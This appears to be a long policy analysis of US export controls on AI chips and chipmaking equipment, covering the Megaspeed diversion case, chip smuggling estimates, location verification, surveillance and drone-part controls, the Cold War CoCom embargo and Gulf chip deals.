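China could escape the restrictions on chips by making its own, so the United States also restricts the machines used to make them. The most important are lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell any to China. An older type, immersion lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light that passes through a thin film of water. A factory can use these older machines to make considerably more advanced chips if it exposes the same layer of a chip several times instead of once.

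The 2022 rule required Americans to get a licence before supporting production of certain advanced chips in China, because chipmaking machines still need engineers and spare parts after they are sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the controls on the equipment. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them to more equipment made outside the United States. Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls, which matter because the United States would find it hard to enforce a ban on Dutch machines if the Dutch government opposed it.

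Two bills would tighten the rules. The MATCH Act would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China, according to McGuire. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, so a president could not simply change the policy as Trump did with the H200. McGuire expected Congress to pass both by the end of 2026, but neither was law on 5 December. A statute would give companies more certainty but would be slower to correct, and any TPP limit or chip name written into it may soon be out of date.

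### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how control can be lost even when the rule is clear. According to McGuire, who draws partly on The New York Times, Megaspeed changed owners about three weeks after the United States announced that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad would need a licence. Ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a new company in Singapore. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

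Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Yet the Chinese technology company Alibaba committed to becoming a major customer, financiers provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

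In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline cited in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. McGuire writes that other Nvidia customers kept supplying Megaspeed, possibly including Aivres. Aivres is an American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Selling chips to Aivres needs no licence, because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

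The affair became public in November 2026, along with an undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The two are not related. House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private for 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

| Allegation | What Huang or Nvidia has said |
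|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China | Admitted: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Huang believes that it did not |
| Nvidia sold chips to customers it believed would divert them | Denied |
| Huang lied when he said there was no evidence of diversion | Denied |
| Alice Huang received secrets from him | He admits the relationship, denies giving her sensitive information and says he did not think she was a Chinese agent |
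| Nvidia ignored a government warning about Megaspeed | Nvidia says it never received a formal one |

Some of Huang's answers had changed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had earlier denied that chips were being diverted, but admitted under oath on 1 December that some had reached China. According to the committee's Republicans, Huang also couldn't recall or didn't know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. On 3 December he told the Senate it was because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment during inspections of its data centres (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

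The sales may have been illegal even if Huang is right that Megaspeed sent no chips to China. If Megaspeed was secretly a Chinese company, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that never left Southeast Asia. The quick change of ownership and the sudden wealth were reasons to ask who controlled it. They don't prove that Nvidia knew, but a company can also break export law by deliberately avoiding the facts, so investigators will want to see what Nvidia's staff asked at the time. Huang has promised to cooperate with government inquiries.

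BIS's opinions suggested that Alibaba's rental of Megaspeed's chips was lawful before November 2026 if Megaspeed was really Singaporean. The data centre could therefore have been legal or illegal depending on who ultimately owned it, which a supplier may be unable to tell from a company register.

BIS can put a company on the Entity List, or send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for sales to a particular customer without a new public rule. Nvidia says when it blocked Megaspeed, BIS had done neither. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, has asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. Officials may have kept quiet to protect an investigation, but meanwhile other suppliers had no official reason to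 stop selling to Megaspeed.

Nobody has said publicly how many chips Megaspeed received or how many are missing. Estimates of total smuggling are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024. It also found that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

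### Checking where the chips are

A buyer who gets chips under an export licence makes promises about their future use, and someone has to check that the buyer keeps them. Location verification would automate part of this checking. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China's coast is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

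A quick reply can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is there, because network congestion also causes delays. Regulators would have to treat slow replies as a reason to inspect. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help find its chips. Nvidia's location software was optional for customers when Reuters reported on it in December 2025, and smugglers would presumably not install it.

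Making verification compulsory would deal with that problem but raise others. Buyers worry that a chip that reports its location might also leak data or let a foreign government switch it off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none and that building them in would help hackers. That argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a timed reply, which can reveal a rough location without giving anyone access to the customer's work. Still, some buyers might prefer a Chinese chip to one subject to US location checks.

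Verification would also miss much of what happened at Megaspeed. A chip can be where the seller said it would be and still belong to a disguised Chinese company or train a Chinese company's model. Detecting this requires checking owners, lenders and major customers. Banks already have to make similar checks to prevent money laundering, at considerable cost and with mixed results. Nvidia has an interest in sales, and its chips often pass through several other companies before they reach a data centre. McGuire sees the affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. Scott asks whether such companies can be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

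Physical inspection is simpler but harder to dispute. If 50 of the 1,000 H200s in the Malaysian order were missing, an inspector who checked 60 serial numbers at random would have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone. This works only if the inspector chooses the numbers and can open any box. The host government must also consent, and Malaysia or Singapore might refuse American officials. BIS would need far more than one officer in the region.

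Congress could also end the exemption for Chinese firms inside the United States. A licence requirement would let BIS examine the buyer before the chips left the seller, though it would also burden Chinese-owned firms that use the chips lawfully in America. Chinese firms in the United States arguably pose less of a risk than a data centre abroad, because American investigators can search their premises and exporting the chips without a required licence is a crime. But if Aivres did supply Megaspeed, those safeguards did not prevent it.

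## Whether restrictions weaken autocratic and aggressive states

Some technology is smuggled past export controls, but the controls can still leave a government with much less than it would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe what a country would have had without the controls, so any apparent effect could have other explanations. The evidence is best for AI chips and much more limited for surveillance tools and drone parts.

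### Computing power in China and the United States

The United States wants its controls to leave China with fewer and weaker AI chips. Researchers compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the recent estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group.

| Quantity | Estimate |
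|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power since 2022 that ended up in the United States | 72% |
| Share that ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| Share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents |

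Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases the two countries' shares on customs records, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chip purchases to get its ownership figure. The results are fairly consistent, since smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock, and adding them to the 5 percent gives China about 8 percent.

The smuggling figure is the least certain, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, account for nine tenths of that total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The paper then adjusts for false claims, chips that never reached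 China, and undetected smuggling, with a median assumption that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling. This method gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each sells, and gives a median of 700,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

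Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and its best chip has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips next to the processor that feed it data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site.

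Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies to limited capital as well as to export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* provides figures that can roughly separate the two causes. It cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 percent more expensive for them. At that price, Chinese companies can buy about 16 percent as much computing power as American ones, compared with 25 percent without the controls. On these figures, the controls reduce the computing power China can buy by nearly 40 percent, but the United States would be well ahead even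 without them.

That calculation may understate the effect, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips. It may also overstate the effect, because the Chinese government itself rejected H20 chips.

### Why a lag of seven months proves little

China trails the United States by much less in AI model capabilities than in computing power. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring of 2026.

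Other measures suggest the gap has nearly gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public comparison of text answers.

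But a model whose answers people like can still do poorly on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the leading models at tasks such as developing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI had earlier estimated open models to be four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. So the lag has probably shrunk but not disappeared.

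Many people take the small lag as proof that the controls failed. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Let k be how many times more computing power the leader has, and g how many times the effective computing power behind the best models grows each year, counting both extra chips and more efficient methods. The follower reaches the leader's present level after:

lag in months = 12 × log k ÷ log g

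Suppose g is 10. With the 6.4-fold advantage above, the lag is 9.7 months. Without the controls, k would be 4 and the lag 7.2 months. A policy that took away nearly 40 percent of China's computing power would therefore lengthen the lag by only two and a half months, because the whole field moves fast. An observer who looked only at the lag might miss the effect of the controls. But the result also means that even a large cut in chips gains little time on the best single model.

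AI Futures Project points out that both countries also divide their chips among different models, so a determined company can gather enough for one competitive training run while the rest of its industry has too few. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues for this reason that controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any individual run. If both countries had equally good models, the one with 72 percent of the computing power could run about seven times as many copies as the one with 10 percent. For an army that wants to process every drone feed, or a laboratory that wants thousands of AI agents doing research, the number of copies may matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

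DeepSeek's V3 model is the usual counterexample. The company put the final training run at 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that this figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry, but not in the conclusion that powerful AI no longer needs large numbers of advanced chips. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed Nvidia to sell, so its success is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

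Chinese models remain close to American ones partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can let a company follow a rival closely without being able to overtake it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, though analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

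The first signs of what happens when both routes narrow appeared in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with two Chinese developers. They said Z.AI's next flagship model was late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These forecasts are anonymous, and companies have reasons to exaggerate the harm a new rule will do them. If Moonshot still releases major models every six months under the rule, that will be better evidence against the controls than any benchmark so far.

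### Surveillance tools

Controls on surveillance technology are meant to stop foreign suppliers from helping governments repress people. In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police and other government bodies, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

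The companies survived the restrictions. Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, and SenseTime listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2021. They might have grown faster without the restrictions, but most of their products don't need chips that only American companies can supply, and Chinese police forces remained willing customers. The restrictions may have had some influence on conduct. In late 2024, the year after the United States restricted five of its subsidiaries in Xinjiang, Hikvision disclosed that it had ended contracts for surveillance projects there, though much of the surveillance network was already in place by then.

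The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, links advanced chips to surveillance of minorities and dissidents in China. These chips are useful for searching years of stored video or joining many databases. A camera that spots a face needs far less computing power, so limiting that power would not easily prevent this sort of repression.

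Since September 2021, the European Union's dual-use regulation has let national authorities require an export licence for cyber-surveillance items that are on no control list, if the items may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

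This rule is closer to the real concern than a limit on chip speed, but it has two weaknesses. It covers items specially designed for covert surveillance. A system that intercepts people's messages easily fits that description, but a city's visible cameras may not, even though a government can also use them for repression. The rule also relies heavily on exporters to ask questions whose answers could lose them the sale. Amnesty International found in 2020, before the rule existed, that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese public bodies, including police. Public data don't show how many such sales the rule has since stopped.

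Even perfect Western controls would leave other suppliers, the largest of which is China. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) covers 1,636 AI export deals with buyers in 136 countries. China accounted for 201 of the facial recognition deals and the United States for 128.

The economists then found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China. They showed no such bias towards American facial recognition or China's other frontier technologies. The economists made these comparisons because richer or larger countries might buy more of everything, and autocracies might trade more with China in general. Like Chinese police departments, autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest. Purchases coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers'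 institutions.

The comparisons make trade in general an unlikely explanation for the pattern. They don't prove that the software weakened institutions, because a ruler who is already dismantling the courts may buy it as one measure among many. Counting deals also doesn't show how large they were. The timing may be the most useful finding for a supplier. A licensing office could treat a rush order from a government facing protests as a warning sign.

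### Western parts in Russian drones

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others banned the sale of a wide range of electronics to Russia. They hoped to reduce Russia's weapons production, or at least make it more expensive.

President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched on the night of 4–5 October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign-made components. About 100,700 were in the 496 drones, or about 200 each. The count includes parts from China and Western countries, and many were probably ordinary items such as connectors and voltage regulators. It is strong evidence that Russia still gets foreign parts. It is also evidence that Russia still needs them, and restrictions can work only if it does.

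Some of the parts run AI. Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U, the drone that can reportedly search for its own targets, has a Chinese-made minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. Students and hobbyists use Jetson modules in small robots, and the cheaper ones cost a few hundred dollars. Even the fastest Orin module has a total processing performance of about 1,100, while the strictest chip controls begin at 4,800. Sanctions forbid selling the modules to Russia anyway, but a distributor in a third country can pass on a box of them far more easily than a rack of data-centre servers.

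Figures on Russia's imports and drone launches are discouraging for supporters of sanctions. The Kyiv School of Economics' research institute found that Russia's imports of the goods most important on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Russia launched 6,297 long-range drones in July 2025, more than ten times as many as a year earlier, according to AFP's count of Ukrainian air force figures. Output might have grown even faster without sanctions, though, since Russia had put its economy on a war footing.

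Prices show a clearer effect. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated in 2025 that Chinese exporters raised the prices of export-controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for buyers elsewhere. This gap makes general inflation an unlikely cause. Part of the increase may be due to payment problems caused by banking sanctions, or to a shift towards better products.

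Whether higher prices hurt a state depends on what it is buying. Suppose a drone costs $50,000, of which $5,000 pays for foreign electronics. An 87 percent increase in the price of the electronics adds $4,350, or less than 9 percent, to the price of the drone, and an army at war will pay that. The same percentage increase on a machine tool that a factory cannot replace would do more damage. So would a long delay, but there is little good public data on delays.

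### What restriction might gain

Supporters most often argue that the controls preserve a lead. Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, democracies are far ahead because governments tightened access to chips and stopped distillation. In the other, China's ruling Communist Party competes near the frontier because they did not. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argues that the controls should stay, because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. Huawei's output supports this view better than the model rankings do. Anthropic may be right, but it competes with Chinese developers and would profit from their troubles, which is a reason to rely on independent estimates instead.

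A second argument is that a supplier should not arm its enemies or equip their police. According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing on Nvidia, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had yet to meet an American who wanted to let China's military use American AI "against us". But many military uses need very little computing power. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These chips are too few to train a leading model, but they may be plenty for developing a system that recognises targets. Controls are much better at limiting how much AI an army runs than at keeping it from having any.

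Restrictions might also give American companies more time to work on safety. Tilmanr and Schaeffer want these companies to be able to slow down and work on making their systems safe, and ask whether China would catch up meanwhile. If much of China's progress depends on American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than the current lag implies. Blocking distillation would help for the same reason. American companies could use the lead to work on safety, but they also race one another, and export licences don't oblige them to spend the extra months that way. The argument would be much stronger if the government tied the controls to a commitment from the companies to slow down at some stated point.

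### What restriction might cost

In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the chip controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Chinese firms did adapt, for example by processing many users' requests together to get more out of weak chips. But DeepSeek still generated most of its answers on Western hardware, and using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, well before the controls, though the controls surely made Chinese companies more willing to buy from Huawei. Huawei's output is still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, but the case for the controls could weaken after 2030, when Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits to make up for its older factories.

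A related complaint is that sellers lose influence over users they turn away. The Trump administration used this argument to defend selling H20s to China, and a country that has stopped selling can no longer threaten to stop. The point is fair for goods the buyer could soon replace, but weaker for chips that nobody else can supply, because the buyer still depends on them, and smuggling is evidence of that. Influence may also come more from models than from chips. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, so companies and governments worldwide could build on a Chinese model wherever it was trained.

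The cost in revenue is easier to measure. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025 because it couldn't sell its H20s to China, equal to about 3 percent of its revenue in the previous financial year. Chipmakers also say that sales fund their research. As long as customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, a chipmaker that loses a Chinese sale can usually sell to someone else. That would change if demand fell, and it doesn't apply to products made only for China, like the H20.

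Restrictions can hurt ordinary people more than companies. In 2019 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, restricted accounts in Iran to comply with American sanctions, although its users there had nothing to do with the country's nuclear programme. GitHub got a licence in January 2021 and restored full service. In 2022 the US Treasury widened a general licence for communication tools to help Iranians get around their government's censorship. Exemptions like these address much of the harm, though programmers waited a year and a half for the first. Chip controls affect individuals less directly because few people own a data-centre chip, but the paperwork might still deter a hospital in Turkmenistan that wants to run its own medical model.

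The most serious objection to restrictions is that they make war more likely. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil. China has answered American controls by restricting rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, and SemiAnalysis cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that Nvidia had to resume sales to get the shipments restarted. Some also fear that if China had no access to Taiwan's chips, it would have less to lose from a war there. The comparison with Japan is weak, because an army without oil stops within months while China can fight with the chips it has. The rare-earth dispute is more worrying because it showed that a restricted country can retaliate where the restricting country is vulnerable, and each side now has a reason to look for more of the other's vulnerabilities. Washington should expect retaliation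 for each new control and decide beforehand whether it is willing to accept it.

### The Cold War embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a historical test of these arguments. From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, later joined by Australia, used it to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its decisions required unanimity.

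The Soviet Union fell behind in computing. In the late 1960s its leaders chose to copy IBM's System/360, which had reached customers in 1965, and the first Soviet versions appeared around 1972. Copying kept the Soviets several years behind, and by the 1980s the gap in microelectronics had become a serious military concern in Moscow. This suggests that an embargoing country's lead can last a long time while the embargo is in place, and that the embargoed country can spend years and a lot of money on self-sufficiency and still remain behind.

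Central planning, rather than the embargo, may explain why Soviet computing lagged. Factories earned bonuses for meeting output targets, which discouraged them from stopping production to introduce something new. The country might therefore have lagged without any embargo, even though it had strong mathematicians and had built respectable computers in the 1950s. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of central planning from those of the embargo. Modern China has fierce competition between private companies, so the Soviet lag is a poor basis for predicting China's progress.

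The Soviet Union also got around CoCom's controls. In 1981 and 1982 the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov gave French intelligence thousands of pages on a Soviet programme to steal and buy Western technology. Between 1982 and 1984 a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, shipped the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials said the sale had done great damage. But Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is unclear how much difference the sale made.

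Export controls also cost the American economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to a 1987 estimate by a panel of the US National Academies. The embargo divided allies as well. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but the Europeans refused, and he gave way within months. CoCom worked best on a short list of items that every supplier agreed were dangerous. ASML's most advanced lithography machines come close to meeting that condition today because they have only one supplier, but cameras and Jetson modules do not.

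The Cold War ended without a direct war between the blocs, but nuclear weapons are a more likely reason than trade policy. The embargo did not prevent détente, and the member countries relaxed or tightened their lists of restricted goods as relations changed.

CoCom's members did not apply its export control lists to dictatorships as such. Portugal was a member while it was a dictatorship. In 1985 the members eased sales to China, a one-party state, because it had become a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union.

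### Who gets chips now

American policy towards the Gulf follows the same pattern. In May 2025 President Trump announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies operating there. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain announced plans to buy several hundred thousand chips over five years. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

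If all 500,000 were Blackwell chips, they would equal about 1.1 million H100s a year, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026. Each authorisation for 35,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, about as many as Horinger has.

The table uses Freedom House's 2025 scores for political rights and civil liberties, on which 100 is the freest.

| Country | Score | Recent use of force abroad | US policy on advanced chips |
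|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | Last full-scale war in 1979; threatens Taiwan | Denial, or case by case for some chips |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Led the bombing of Yemen from 2015, at the request of Yemen's recognised government | Large sales authorised |
| Russia | 12 | Invaded Ukraine | Denial |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Joined the war in Yemen; denies arming a side in Sudan, which UN experts found credible | Large sales authorised |
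| Malaysia | 53 | None | Licence for most buyers since November 2026 |
| Israel | 73 | Struck Iran and Qatar in 2025, among others | Exempt from the 2023 licence rule |

How autocratic or aggressive a country is doesn't predict its entry in the last column. Saudi Arabia has the same freedom score as China. Malaysia is peaceful and freer than either, but it needs licences because chips pass through it. The pattern makes sense only if the United States restricts its rivals and the places that might supply them.

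The Gulf deals have a serious rationale. The Carnegie Endowment notes that permits, power grids and political opposition hold back data centres in America, while Gulf states offer energy and capital. If the United States refused, Gulf governments might turn to Huawei. An American operator on site can also monitor how the chips are used, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. These conditions address leaks to China but do much less about Emirati repression. In 2019 American officials told The New York Times that ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, was a spying tool for the Emirati government, though the app's makers denied this.

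The sales also raise suspicions about motive. The New York Times reported in 2025 that an Emirati state-backed fund had used a cryptocurrency issued by the Trump family's company for a $2 billion transaction around the time of the chip negotiations. The Times found no evidence that one was offered in return for the other.

A restriction can be useful even when it is applied selectively. Keeping guidance chips from Russia helps Ukrainians regardless of what Saudi Arabia buys. But a government that justifies its controls by the treatment of Uyghurs, and then supplies other states that jail their critics, should expect people to conclude that human rights were not the reason. It could regain some credibility by including conditions against repression in every large chip licence, such as a ban on use by security agencies, logs open to outside inspectors, and a right to stop deliveries.

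### When a democracy wages an unlawful war

A restriction based on a list of autocracies would exempt an elected government no matter whom it attacked. But under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility for it, even if the state it helps is a democracy.

Suppliers have occasionally acted on this idea. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel because it saw a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza, though it exempted most parts for the F-35 fighter. A year later Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian and its partners reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Both decisions responded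 to Israel's conduct without treating it as an enemy. Under the same test, suppliers would have to consider the UN mission's finding that the United States probably committed a war crime in Minab.

The British and Microsoft decisions concerned how a war was fought. Deciding whether a war itself is unlawful is harder, because the attacker usually claims self-defence. The Security Council could decide, but its permanent members can veto any finding against themselves or their allies. A General Assembly vote is a possible substitute. In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore Russia's aggression and five voted against. The Assembly held no such vote on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so a rule that required one would not have applied to that war. A supplier could instead ask its own courts or an independent legal panel, which would be quicker but easier for its government to influence.

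A workable rule might have two levels. After credible findings of serious violations, suppliers would stop providing the items used in them, such as targeting software or a particular unit's servers. If the Assembly or an international court found that a state had committed aggression, suppliers would stop providing everything useful for the offensive. They could still provide interceptors and warning systems that protect civilians, since people in an aggressor's cities may also come under missile attack.

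Applying such restrictions to the United States would take unusual courage. The Netherlands and Taiwan have the means, because they control machines and factories that American AI companies can't do without. But they also depend on American protection, and the US already claims legal authority over much of what they export.
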